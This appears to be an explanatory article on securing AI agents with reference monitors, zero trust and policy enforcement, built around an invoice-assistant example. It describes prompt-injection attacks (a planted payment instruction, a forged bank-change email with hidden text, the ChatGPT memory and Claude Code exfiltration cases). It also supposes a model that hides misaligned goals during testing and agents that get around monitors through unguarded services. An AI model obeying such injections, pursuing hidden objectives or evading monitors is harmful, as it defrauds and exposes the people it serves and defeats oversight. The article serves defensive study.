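# Defence in depth, zero trust and secure design for systems built around components that cannot be formally verified

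## The three principles, and why a large model cannot be verified

Defence in depth, zero trust and secure by design are principles of security engineering, the discipline of building computer systems that keep working as intended when a part breaks or an attacker interferes. They grew out of experience with components that nobody could fully trust, such as programs with undiscovered bugs, accounts with stolen passwords, and laptops that carried malicious software into the office. Large AI models are a newer component of this kind. They are trained neural networks, usually language models, that take in text and produce text. Companies now connect them to mailboxes, databases and payment systems, although nobody can prove what a model will output for every possible input.

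### The principles and their origins

Defence in depth means using several protections so that the failure of one does not defeat the whole. The term comes from the military, where an army that holds several lines, one behind the other, can lose the first without losing the position. Nuclear engineers adopted it for reactors, where the metal cladding of the fuel, the sealed cooling circuit and the containment building each hold back radioactive material if the barrier inside it leaks. Around 2000, the US National Security Agency (NSA) applied the idea to information security in a strategy that spread protections across people, technology and operations. How much a second layer adds depends on whether it fails in the same cases as the first, and the image of successive lines makes this seem easier to establish than it is.

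Zero trust means deciding each access request on its own evidence, without trusting it because it comes from inside the network. The older practice put a firewall around the company network and trusted every machine behind it, so an intruder who got past the firewall could move about freely. John Kindervag, then an analyst at the research firm Forrester, named the alternative zero trust in 2010. Google rebuilt its internal access along similar lines after a 2009 break-in to its corporate network. In its programme, called BeyondCorp, an employee's access to an application depends on who the employee is and the state of the device, not on the network the request comes from. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a general zero trust architecture in 2020 as Special Publication 800-207.

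Secure by design means building protection into a system's architecture and defaults so that whole classes of flaw cannot occur. For example, a programming language that manages memory safely prevents most memory-corruption bugs, which would otherwise have to be patched one at a time. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has run a campaign called Secure by Design since April 2023, urging software makers to take on security work they had been leaving to their customers.

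The substance is much older. In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, surveyed a field in which penetration exercises had succeeded against every general-purpose system that testers tried. They traced the difficulty to the nature of the requirement. A secure system must prevent all unauthorised use, and to show that it does, one would have to anticipate every possible threat. Since nobody knew how to build a system without flaws, they offered eight design principles that tend to make flaws fewer and less serious:

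- Economy of mechanism: keep the protection mechanism small and simple enough to inspect line by line.
- Fail-safe defaults: refuse access unless a rule grants it.
- Complete mediation: check every access to every object.
- Open design: let security rest on secret keys, never on a secret design.
- Separation of privilege: where feasible, require two separate keys for one access.
- Least privilege: give each program and each user only the permissions the job needs.
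- Least common mechanism: share as little machinery as possible between users.
- Psychological acceptability: make protection easy enough that people apply it correctly by habit.

Saltzer and Schroeder's eight design principles of 1975 include fail-safe defaults, which Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, illustrates with a shop's emergency exit that does not let outsiders in. Zero trust is largely two others, complete mediation and least privilege, applied to company networks. Defence in depth is not one of the eight, but *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) calls it the most prominent of the few principles that the field has added since. Saltzer and Schroeder meant the eight as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a violation is a reason to look harder at a design. Economy of mechanism, the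 principle that a design should be simple enough to inspect, therefore counts heavily against using a large model as a protection mechanism, because nobody can inspect billions of trained numbers line by line.

### What a proof can cover: the seL4 kernel

Saltzer and Schroeder noted that no complete method existed for excluding flaws from large general-purpose systems. Formal verification now provides such a method for small systems. It is a machine-checked mathematical proof that an implementation meets a written specification. Its best-known success in operating systems is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that runs with full control of the hardware and keeps all other programs apart.

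In outline, engineers write a specification in formal logic of how each call a program can make to the kernel may change the kernel's state. They also give the kernel's source code an exact mathematical meaning. Then they prove that the specification allows everything the code can do, for any call and in any state it can reach. A program called a proof assistant checks every step of the proof. Because the proof covers every case and testing covers only some, the seL4 developers say that verification can prove the absence of bugs, while testing can only show their presence.

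This takes a lot of work. *Proof Statistics*, published by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the seL4 kernel, reports that seL4 had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly when the group completed the proof in 2009. The proof covered 7,500 lines of the C and ran to 200,000 lines, about 27 for each line verified. The whole project took about 25 person-years, including design and new tools, and the group thought it could repeat the work in under 10. Testing and student projects had found 16 bugs in the C code before verification began in earnest, and verification found another 144. The proofs have since grown to 1.3 million lines, and seL4's *Fact Sheet* reports no violation of a verified property since 2009. That is the project's own count, but the proofs are public and anyone can check them.

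A proof rests on assumptions. The 2009 seL4 proof assumed, among other things, that the compiler and hardware were correct. Later work extended the proof down to the binary code on some processors, but it still assumes correct hardware. A proof also depends on its specification being right, and the seL4 developers warn that proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean".

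### Why no such proof exists for a large model

seL4 was a feasible target because its developers could write down what it should do, because it was small, and because programs can address it only through a fixed set of calls. A large model has none of these advantages.

Formal verification needs a precise specification of correct behaviour. For a kernel, logic can express the correct effect of a request to write to a page of memory as a statement about the kernel's state. Specifying a language model's correct response to an email that claims to come from a supplier would require defining "genuine invoice" or "attempted fraud" in terms of sequences of tokens, the word fragments that the model reads and writes. No such definitions exist, and according to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), neither does an adequate mathematical model of the space of tokens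 or of changes in meaning. Even "the same request in other words" has no formal counterpart. Some narrow properties are easy to state, such as "every proposed payment goes to an account on this list", but ordinary code can check such properties on each output as it appears, which takes far less work than proving them about the model.

Size is the better-studied obstacle. A neural network computes its output by passing numbers through layers of simple units, and its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, determine what each unit does. A verifier takes a trained network, a set of permitted inputs and a required property of the output, and computes bounds on the value that each unit can take. Suppose a unit subtracts an input between 0.1 and 0.3 from an input between 0.2 and 0.4. The result lies between −0.1 and 0.3. Many networks then apply a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged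 and turns negative ones into zero. Because the result could be positive or negative, the verifier must either use a loose bound or split the problem into two cases. With n such units there can be 2ⁿ cases, which is more than 10¹⁵ for 50 units. Good verifiers can avoid most of this splitting, but not all of it.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best tool in this annual competition settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, about 94%, either by proving the property or by finding a counterexample. The networks in these problems are small or have few inputs, and usually both. The table lists some of the competition's benchmarks.

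| Network | Parameters | Numbers in the input | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | 30 | same class throughout a region around a sentence |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | ten written properties of the turn advice |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | same label when each pixel value shifts by up to 1/255 |
| Image generator with a checking network | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | distance shown in the image matches the distance requested |
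| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | same label when some or all pixel values change slightly |

GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, nearly 1,300 times as many as the largest network in the table. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the largest network in the previous year's contest also had 138 million parameters. Size alone understates the difficulty, because language models are transformers, which use more complicated arithmetic between the layers than VGG-16 does. The networks in the competition's pure transformer benchmark have at most 76,000 parameters, and its proposers had to cut the number of layers and replace one of the standard operations to make verification tractable.

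Verification is not routine for smaller networks either. For another benchmark in the 2026 contest, a researcher took six image classifiers trained to be easy to certify and gave a leading verifier up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 questions about them. It ran out of time on 2,994. This kind of training also reduces accuracy. The two networks built to withstand the largest disturbances classified under 58% of ordinary test images correctly, and the verifier could certify them on only about 35%. The verifiers also have bugs. Eight of the thirteen tools in the competition gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

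Even if someone solved the problem of size, a proof would still need a defined set of inputs, and the inputs of a language model are open-ended. Most of the competition's benchmarks consider only small disturbances around given examples, or part of the input space, according to the proposal for one exception. That benchmark covers every state within fixed bounds, but its networks have between two and six inputs and at most about 4,000 parameters. For a language model, we lack a description of the relevant inputs that a proof could use. The number of possible emails would not itself prevent a proof, since proofs routinely cover infinite sets, and the seL4 proof holds for every sequence of calls.

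The sentence classifier in the table shows what researchers do instead. A language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The researchers generate variations of the sentence, draw the smallest box that contains the numbers for all of them, and prove that a small network puts every point in the box into the right class. They suggest using such networks as filters in front of larger systems, which is sensible. The proof is sound for the small network, but it does not cover the language model that produced the numbers, or a rewording that falls outside the box.

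"Cannot be verified" therefore means "cannot at present", and some of the obstacles may be overcome. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* predicts that proofs of individual properties will become feasible for models with billions of parameters. Two researchers used an AI coding tool to build the runner-up in the 2026 competition in two months, which suggests that verifiers could improve faster than their flat record since 2025 implies. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) looks for correspondences between transformers and simpler machines that mathematicians can already analyse, and *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) aims at guaranteed limits on the probability of an unsafe output rather than a proof that none can occur. All of this work would help with the problem of size, and some of it with rare events, but it would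 not supply the missing specification, which seems the harder gap to close for a system with authority over money.

### Unverifiable, untested and hostile

An unverifiable component is one for which no proof of this kind can currently be given, however well its makers have tested it. Developers test large models at length, and a model may handle a particular task more reliably than the program or clerk it replaces, but these tests do not guarantee how it will behave on inputs the developers did not try. A hostile component is one that works against the interests of the system's owner, which is a separate question from whether it can be verified. Such a component can be fully understood, and analysts have taken many malicious programs apart down to the last instruction.

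Designers often treat a component as if it were hostile without believing that it is. Operating systems have long treated programs this way. In the simplest arrangement that Saltzer and Schroeder describe, the hardware holds two numbers for each running program, the lowest memory address it may use and the length of the range above it, and checks every memory reference against them. Only one privileged program, the supervisor, can change the numbers. The hardware blocks any reference outside the range, whether it comes from a typing error or an attempt to steal data, so nobody needs to determine the cause.

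The supervisor and the checking hardware in this example form the trusted computing base, the parts of a system that must work correctly for its security to hold. Everything outside the base may misbehave without breaking the protection. Security engineers try to keep the base small because a flaw in any part of it breaks the protection and because they can hope to verify only a small one.

### Agents

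A model that only produces text can do limited damage by itself. An agent is a model connected to tools, so its output causes actions in other systems. The model emits a tool call, which is a request that software carry out an action such as reading a file or sending a payment. The software does so and returns the result as text. The model then reads the result and emits the next call. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) describe this loop in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* and ask where its trusted computing base lies. In many current agents, the only thing that stops a forbidden action is the model's training not to request it, so the model is part of that base.

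Christodorescu and colleagues compare this with a memory protection that works most of the time. Processors can mark a region of memory as data so that its contents are never executed as a program, and other defences rely on that guarantee. A mark that held in 99% of cases would be of little use, because an attacker would look for the remaining 1%. They call building provable defences on such a foundation "perhaps impossible". That judgement concerns systems that keep the model inside the trusted computing base. It leaves open the older strategy of moving the model outside and putting a small, checkable component between it and anything of value. One such component is a reference monitor, which tests every request against explicit rules.

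Attackers reach the model through the material it reads. In prompt injection, text in that material causes the model to follow an outsider's instructions. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an AI travel agent that queries a flight-search service controlled by an attacker. The service returns flight data with a note telling the agent to authorise a $500 payment to the attacker's account, and an agent without further protection may comply. Filtering out all instructions would not solve the problem, because agents often need to follow text they find while working. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent that has to summarise a software bug report, discovers that the report depends on another one, and usefully decides to summarise both. The harmful case differs in where the instruction came from and how far it changes the task, but a model cannot reliably judge either.

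### The invoice assistant

A company might use an agent to handle its invoices. This invoice assistant reads 1,000 incoming emails a day, with their attachments, so anyone who knows the email address can put text in front of the model. It can look up supplier records, which hold names, bank details and past invoices, and it can propose payments, each with a payee, an account number, an amount and a line of reference text. It cannot move money or change a supplier record, so its makers have already partly applied least privilege. The rest of the system determines what happens to a proposal.

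Its output can do harm through mistakes. A European invoice for "1.250" euros means one thousand two hundred and fifty, but a model may read it as one and a quarter. If the assistant mishandles one email in a thousand, the company gets one such case every day. However, nobody designs these errors to achieve a goal, and many of them produce proposals that look odd to the next person or program that handles them.

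The calculation is different for manipulation by outsiders, because the attacker chooses the input and can try again. An attacker might send an email that imitates a known supplier, announces a change of bank, and includes an instruction in white type for the assistant to treat the new account as confirmed. Suppose such an email succeeds one time in a hundred and attempts are independent. An attacker who sends 100 of them, a tenth of one day's post, gets at least one through with a probability of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attackers do better, since they learn from failures and reuse what works. An attacker could also extract information by injecting an instruction to copy another supplier's bank details into the reference line of a small, legitimate-looking payment. The payee would then read them on a bank statement.

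The remaining cause of harm lies in the model itself. Training rewards outputs that score well on some measure, and it can give a model objectives that its developers did not intend. A model rewarded for clearing a queue of invoices might have learned to approve doubtful ones, because querying the supplier keeps the case open. No outsider is involved, and no single email looks suspicious. Testing will understate the problem if the model behaves differently when it detects signs of a test. Security research on agents has covered this cause less than manipulation. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, assume that the user's own agent is benign and defend it against corrupted services. How often trained models acquire such objectives is disputed, but without a proof the company cannot rule them out in the model it has bought.

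The invoice assistant's trusted computing base depends on which promise the company wants to keep. "No payment goes to an account that is missing from the supplier records" can hold even if the model is wrong, manipulated or pursuing a goal of its own, provided that other software checks each proposed payment against the records and the records are sound. But if the model alone judges whether an invoice is genuine, the promise "No payment goes out for work that nobody did" depends on the model, regardless of the other safeguards.

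## A checkpoint outside the model: the reference monitor

The invoice company's promise to pay only accounts in its supplier records depends on a reference monitor, the software that checks each proposed payment. The idea comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the US Air Force, which wanted to run secret and unclassified work on the same computers. Users held different clearances and some could run their own programs, so guards and locked doors could not protect against a user who was allowed to log in. The study therefore placed the defence inside the machine, at the point where a running program asks for a file, a device or another program. The monitor checks each request against a list of what that user may do and allows it only if it is on the list.

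Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does this:

1. The system must always invoke it. Any program that can skip the check becomes part of the security mechanism, and must then meet the other two requirements itself.
2. It must be tamper-proof, because a program that can alter the monitor can give itself any permission.
3. It must be small enough for engineers to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it decides correctly in every case.

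Commercial systems of the time failed this test. Anderson's example was a Honeywell computer whose hardware kept each user's program inside its own memory. But the program had to call the operating system, GCOS III, for input and output, and most of GCOS III ran with the memory check switched off. GCOS III itself could not qualify as the monitor, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to test completely and several penetration exercises against it had already succeeded.

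The concept also assumes that the hardware works, that the communication lines are protected, and that the system has correctly identified each user. Identity is harder to establish for an agent that acts on someone else's authority.

### One payment request

Suppose a printing firm sends an invoice for €840 and the assistant proposes to pay it. The software that runs tool calls passes the proposal to the monitor. The model has no password for the payment system, so it cannot make the payment any other way.

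The monitor then looks up the rules for payments. Suppose there are four: the account must match the supplier record, the invoice must not have been paid before, the amount must be below €5,000, and the reference line must have the form of an invoice number. The monitor fetches the supplier record from the database itself, because a manipulated model could misreport what the record contains.

If all four rules hold, the monitor passes the request on. If any rule fails, or if the database does not respond, the monitor refuses the request and returns the reason as text, and the model can refer the invoice to a clerk. In either case, the monitor writes the request, the values it compared and the decision to a log that the model cannot change. The log does not prevent anything by itself, but staff need it to find out what happened.

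Now suppose the email is a forgery that gives a new bank account, and the model proposes a payment to that account. The monitor blocks the payment because the account does not match the one on record.

The guarantee follows from two premises. Every payment passes through the monitor, and the monitor allows only payments to accounts in the supplier records. Therefore, every payment that leaves the company goes to an account in the records. Neither premise involves the model, so the conclusion holds whatever led the model to propose the payment, and even if the company replaces the model.

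The company still has to trust the monitor's code, the rules and the supplier records, and it has to trust that there is no second route to the payment system. If a clerk changes the supplier record because of the forged email, the monitor will approve the payment. The monitor must also safely handle any input the model sends. For example, a reference line of ten million characters must not crash it and let payments through unchecked.

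### What a monitor can enforce

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) worked out which policies such a mechanism can enforce. It considered every mechanism that watches a program's steps as they happen and stops the program before a forbidden step. Such a mechanism has information only about the steps so far, not about what the program will do next or might have done instead.

A monitor can enforce a policy only if the policy meets three conditions. First, one must be able to judge each sequence of steps by itself, without comparing it with other sequences the program could have produced. Let P(s) be true when the sequence s is acceptable. Second, no later step can repair a violation, so if P(t) is false for a finite sequence t, P must be false for t followed by anything. Third, every violation must show after a finite number of steps, so if P(s) is false for any s, even an endless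 one, P must already be false for some finite opening part of s. Policies of this kind are called safety properties, and they require that some specified bad thing never happens.

Schneider wrote such policies as state machines. His simplest example forbids a program to send messages once it has read a file. The invoice company might want a rule that after a supplier's bank account changes, no payment goes to that supplier until a clerk has confirmed the new account by telephone. The monitor keeps one of two states for each supplier, starting with "confirmed" for existing suppliers:

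| Current state | Account changes | Clerk confirms account | Payment requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | go to unconfirmed | stay | allow |
| Unconfirmed | stay | go to confirmed | refuse |

A violation is a finite sequence of events in which a payment follows a change with no confirmation in between. This rule would also catch the forgery that deceived the clerk, provided the clerk rings the number already on file and not the one in the email.

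A monitor cannot enforce every policy. "Every genuine invoice is eventually paid" is not a safety property, because after any finite wait the payment could still come. Adding a 30-day deadline makes it one, since a violation is then certain after a finite time, but the monitor still cannot enforce it, because blocking actions does not keep the deadline from passing. Schneider makes the same point about guarantees of access to a resource within a fixed time. His result is therefore that a run-time monitor can enforce only safety properties, though not all of them. Restrictions on what an observer can infer from the system's behaviour fail the first condition, so monitors can only enforce stricter substitutes, for example by labelling data.

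"Do not mislead the supplier" is unenforceable for a more basic reason. A misleading email is a finite event, so the policy has a form that a monitor could enforce. But the state machine also needs a computable test that sorts each step into allowed and forbidden, and whether an email misleads depends on the facts and on what the supplier will infer. The same sentence, "We will pay on Friday", can be true, mistaken or a lie. The company could instead require every email to use one of a dozen approved templates, with dates copied from the payment system. The monitor could enforce that rule, but it would block many honest emails, and a template sent at the wrong moment could still mislead.

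Schneider's analysis implies that several monitors in a row enforce all their policies at once, so a company can add a rule without revising the old ones. Ruling out more sequences of actions never breaks a safety property, but a system with every action ruled out can do nothing.

### Eleven attacks on agents

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA, several universities and security firms, argues that developers should build agents this way. They should treat the model as an untrusted component, as operating systems treat programs, and enforce security outside it. A well-behaved model makes the system easier to defend, but the system's security must not depend on the model's behaviour alone.

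As evidence the paper takes eleven attacks that researchers demonstrated on real products and assigns each to the security principles it broke:

| Principle broken | Number | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow | 11 | all |
| Least privilege | 6 | Microsoft Copilot, Devin (exposed ports), Devin (leaked secrets), Cursor, Claude Code, AI ClickFix |
| Complete mediation | 3 | Microsoft Copilot, DeepSeek, Terminal DiLLMa |
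| Tamper resistance of the trusted base | 2 | ChatGPT memory, Amp |
| Allowance for human error | 2 | ChatGPT Operator, AI ClickFix |

The attack on ChatGPT's memory targeted its app for Apple computers, which could store facts about the user for later conversations. Text in a hostile document or web page caused the app to store an attacker's instruction among these memories. From then on, the app sent the user's conversations to the attacker's server by including them in the address of an invisible image. The memory should have been treated as trusted storage, but text from outside sources could change it. The app could also contact any server, even when the user's request did not require it.

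In the other case, a hidden instruction in a code file led Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to read secret keys and leak them from the developer's machine. Claude Code asked for human approval before many commands that could send data to unknown domains, but its list of exempt commands included a common network-testing command. That command looks up a machine's name in the domain name system (DNS) before contacting the machine, and the lookup itself can carry data out. Schneider warned of this kind of gap in 2000, noting that the strength of a rule against sending depends on how it defines "send", and that some ways to send may lie "buried deep within the bowels of the target".

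The table is weaker evidence than its eleven ticks for information flow suggest. Ten of the eleven attacks come from the blog of one security researcher, Johann Rehberger, so they are not a random sample of agent failures. The table also omits two violations that the paper describes in its text: the ChatGPT attack broke least privilege, and the Cursor attack broke complete mediation. The cases show that principles from the 1970s describe these failures well, but not whether a monitor would have prevented them without unacceptable drawbacks. The paper's optimistic conclusion depends on solving several research problems.

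### Why the policy is hard to write

Permissions are harder to set in advance for an agent than for an app on an operating system. The developer of a phone app knows what the app is for and can list its permissions before anyone installs it. An agent receives its task from the user, in ordinary language, and the next task may need different permissions. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects. A tight policy allows the agent only to open that issue and write in its comment box. Then the user asks for a summary of the issue. The system can clear the agent's memory and derive a new policy, which is safe but discards useful work, or it can derive the new policy while text from the issue, which an attacker may have tampered with, is still in the model's input.

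This problem mostly doesn't affect the invoice assistant, because it has one job. A second problem does affect it, because people state rules at one level of meaning and software enforces them at another. "Do not reveal one supplier's data to another" is a rule about meaning, but the monitor checks a reference line, where an account number can be disguised as an invoice number. The gap is more obvious with agents that operate a web browser, since a rule about mouse clicks can hardly express "do not delete the project". Christodorescu and colleagues describe a system that instead checks the messages the browser sends to the website, where a request to delete something is recognisable. This works where such a layer exists and the website's developers say what its messages mean.

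A second model that judges whether each request is acceptable cannot guarantee that both gaps are closed. It would interpret "sensitive" and "misleading" well enough in most cases, but it fails Anderson's third requirement because a large model is too big to inspect and no specification exists to prove it against. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* allows a trusted base to be probabilistic, as it is in cryptography. However, cryptography's error probabilities rest on problems that mathematicians believe to be hard, and no comparable argument bounds a language model's errors. An attacker can also search for inputs that deceive both the acting model and the judging model, and how often such models fail on the same cases has to be measured. A model can still be a useful extra check behind a fixed rule.

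### Models that write rules, software that enforces them

Many recent designs therefore use a model to write the policy and ordinary software to enforce it. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, in which a model writes a new policy for each task. The model receives the user's request, the tools' documentation and context the developer has marked as trusted, such as a list of known addresses, but never the contents of incoming emails. For the task "answer urgent work emails", it might allow sending only from the user's own account to addresses at the company, and forbid deletion. A small program then checks each action against these rules.

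Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on 20 office tasks with an agent built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google model. The agent completed an average of 14.0 tasks without any policy, 12.0 with Conseca, 12.2 with a fixed policy that banned only deletion, and none with one that banned all changes. When the researchers planted an email asking for messages about security flaws to be forwarded, Conseca blocked the forwarding except where the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. Without a policy, the agent forwarded the messages even when its task was only to sort the mail. One planted email is weak evidence of security, and the researchers call their results preliminary. They also note that a policy writer that is not allowed to read the emails cannot foresee actions that depend on their contents, a limit that would matter to the invoice company. *Extending the Formalism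 and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that the design assumes a safe policy writer, and that a compromised agent could look for harmful plans that the policy allows.

*Progent* (2025) also has a model write rules for each task on which tools the agent may call and with what arguments, and lets it revise them as results come in. *ConfGuard* (2026) describes a safeguard that prevents an attack from using these revisions to silently widen what the agent may do. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) provide the most useful test of Progent in *NOMOS*, a competing design that derives the rules from the organisation's written policy rather than from the user's request. They ran both systems on the banking part of AgentDojo, a benchmark that mixes ordinary tasks with planted instructions, using the same open 26-billion-parameter model as the agent.

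| System | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 46.5% | 64.9% | 79.2% |
| *Progent*, rules written by a model | 5.6% | 52.1% | 62.5% |
| Gate of Yu and colleagues | 0.0% | 67.4% | 70.8% |

Progent's developers report better figures for their second version across AgentDojo. Rules written by a model cut the share of attacks that succeed from 39.9% to 1.0%, but also lowered the share of tasks completed by three percentage points. Rules written by hand cut successful attacks to zero. Yu and colleagues work for a company and tested their own system against Progent on only 16 banking tasks. They could not test Progent with its hand-written rules because those rules are not public. The difference between the two systems in tasks completed when not under attack is not statistically significant.

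Twelve of the sixteen attacks that got past Progent came from two tasks that asked the agent to pay a bill, one of them "pay the bill, like last month". The request does not name an account, so rules derived from it could not specify one, and the attacker's account number passed. The gate had a rule from the written policy that money may go only to payees the user has named or paid before, and it refused every attempt. But in one of the two tasks the genuine account number also appeared only in the bill, so the gate refused the legitimate payment too. The invoice company would have the same problem with the first invoice from every new supplier, and a clerk would have to add the supplier first. In 8 of 288 attack runs the agent also sent the planted payment to an already known payee, which the rule permits. A rule about accounts also does not catch a registered supplier who overcharges. That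 requires a further rule that compares the amount with the purchase order, much as *ConfGuard* checks an industrial agent's values against a physical model of the machine.

Yu and colleagues also counted the errors a model makes when it translates a written policy into rules. Their model turned the clause "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that perform the login, until the user had logged in. Simple automatic checks repaired or rejected 37% of the 79 candidate rules for an airline's customer service and 13% of the 53 for a shop. A stronger model still made the same kinds of error. Another rule passed the checks, but when the team replayed old conversations, it blocked 95.9% of the calls to one tool in runs that had completed the task correctly.

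With the surviving rules in force, the share of data-changing calls that broke policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop. These violations are mostly an agent's own mistakes, with no attacker involved. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which uses rules checked with the proof assistant Lean, likewise stopped 338 changes that the customer had not confirmed. Preventing such mistakes can also increase the number of completed tasks. According to *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), a forbidden change to a booking can make the task impossible to finish, whereas an agent whose change is refused still has a chance to do the task properly. Yu and colleagues report that four hand-written checks in that work raised one small model's success rate on airline tasks from 29.6% to 42.0%.

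Benchmark figures can also understate what a monitor achieves. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) examined 51 simulated chat workspace runs that AgentDojo had scored as successful attacks. The agent had attempted 177 calls toward the attacker's goal, and the monitor had refused all of them, but AgentDojo counts attempts even when they are refused. The monitor does have a gap, which the paper acknowledges. It checks tool calls but not the agent's final written answer, so an attack that only changes the answer gets through.

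None of this proves that the rules are right. *ToolGuardian* (2026) warns that a consistent rule set can be consistently wrong, and recommends testing it with scenarios written by other people. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes the ideal as a formal policy that agrees with the one written in ordinary language on every request, in every situation the system can reach. No program can check that agreement with certainty, because ordinary language is ambiguous. The invoice assistant's rules fit on a page, so a careful accountant can read them all, which is probably the best argument for giving agents narrow jobs.

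### Would a robust model be enough?

Some developers would rather train the model to resist attacks, which can greatly reduce the number that succeed. Yu and colleagues cite an attack success rate of 1.9% on AgentDojo for Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore planted instructions. That is close to Progent's rate with model-written rules, and a company using SecAlign has no policy to maintain.

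*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that instructions in ordinary language are ambiguous, so a model that decides for itself what the user has authorised will sometimes decide wrongly, and that small changes in the input can alter its behaviour. Its stronger point is that a rate of 1.9% describes a fixed set of attacks, and an attacker will look for one outside the set. The monitor refuses unknown accounts whichever attack is tried. Its rules can also be tightened without losing protection, since a narrower policy still forbids everything the old one did, while retraining a model may fix one weakness and open another. A larger model is not necessarily more robust either. In *LEANGUARD*'s tests of unguarded small models, direct attacks succeeded 46.7% of the time against one with 0.8 billion parameters and 74.4% against one with 9 billion, although these results are weak evidence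 about the largest models.

The reply works only for promises that someone can write as rules, which still excludes a promise to pay only for work actually done. A capable agent may also get around the monitor through a shared service that nobody thought to guard, as OpenAI's agents did in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026.

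## Zero trust for agents: identity, authority and the limits of authentication

A reference monitor may apply different rules to different users, so a company needs a reliable way to identify who is making each request. Anderson's 1972 study assumed that the system had already done this, which was reasonable when a user was a person at a terminal. But a payment request from the invoice assistant involves more than one party. The assistant sends it, a clerk in the accounts department gave the assistant the task, and a stranger's email may have prompted it. Zero trust is the obvious method to try because it bases each decision on evidence about who is asking and in what circumstances.

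### The decision and the signals behind it

*Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) sets out the design on which current guidance for AI agents still builds. It puts two components between a requester and the requested resource. A policy enforcement point in front of the resource opens or closes the connection, as directed by a policy decision point. Within the decision point, a policy engine makes and logs the decision, and a policy administrator carries it out by issuing a session credential and configuring the enforcement point. All these components communicate over a separate channel that ordinary programs cannot reach directly.

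Together these components form a reference monitor for a whole network instead of a single machine, and its effectiveness depends heavily on where the company puts the enforcement points. Rose and colleagues illustrate this with an airport, where passengers pass one checkpoint and then mix freely in the departure area. Everyone there is trusted equally, and the checkpoint cannot apply any further rules to them. Zero trust moves the checkpoint closer to the gate, which shrinks the area behind it.

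The policy engine bases its decisions on the access rules, logs of recent activity, outside reports of new attacks, and a directory of people, programs and their roles. It also uses a monitoring system that checks whether the requesting device has current software or known weaknesses. The engine can use a criteria-based method, which grants access only if every condition holds, or a score-based method, which gives each signal a value xᵢ and a weight wᵢ and grants access if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … exceeds a threshold for that resource.

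If the invoice company approved payments by score, a familiar device and a normal hour could outweigh an unknown bank account. It should therefore require the account to match the supplier record, and use scores only for signals that are merely suggestive.

The design also concentrates risk. An administrator who makes a mistake in the engine's rules can expose or disable everything they protect, and if the decision point goes offline, nobody can work. The decision point therefore belongs to the trusted computing base and needs the same care as the monitor's code.

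### One request, from login to expiry

Suppose the printing firm's invoice for €840 arrives while a clerk is logged in and has assigned the day's post to the assistant. Existing standards cover most of what follows, and Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) list the main candidates in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

1. **The assistant proves its own identity.** The software that runs the assistant holds a private key and uses it to sign a challenge. A framework called SPIFFE issues such identities to running programs. The key never enters the model's input, because a manipulated model could repeat anything it has read.
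2. **The assistant shows whom it acts for.** When the clerk logged in, the login service issued a signed token, a small digital pass, which says that she has authorised the assistant to process invoices. The usual standard is OAuth 2.0, which lets one application act for a person without that person's password.
3. **The assistant receives a credential for this task.** An authorisation service checks both proofs and issues a new token that covers one payment. It includes only permissions that both the assistant and the clerk have.
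4. **The decision point judges the request.** The assistant sends its proposal and the token to the enforcement point in front of the payment queue. The decision point checks that the token is genuine and current, that the assistant is still on the company's register of agents, and that the clerk still works in accounts. Then it applies the payment rules.
5. **The credential expires.** After five minutes the token stops working, and the next invoice needs a new one. If the clerk changes jobs at noon, the assistant loses her authority at its next request.

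The token for this payment might contain the following.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Agent | invoice assistant |
| Acting for | the clerk |
| Action | propose one payment |
| Payee | the printing firm's account on record |
| Amount | at most €840 |
| Accepted by | the payment queue only |
| Valid for | five minutes |

Ordinary OAuth tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post on agent identity, points to an extension called DPoP, which requires the sender to prove with each request that it also holds a particular private key. A thief who copies only the token cannot use it.

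In the third step, the authorisation service should take the payee from the supplier record and the amount from the purchase order. If it copies them from the model's request instead, a manipulated model will receive a valid token for the wrong payment. Some suppliers work without purchase orders, and for them the amount in the token is only as reliable as the model's reading of the invoice.

### The Drift theft and the price of standing access

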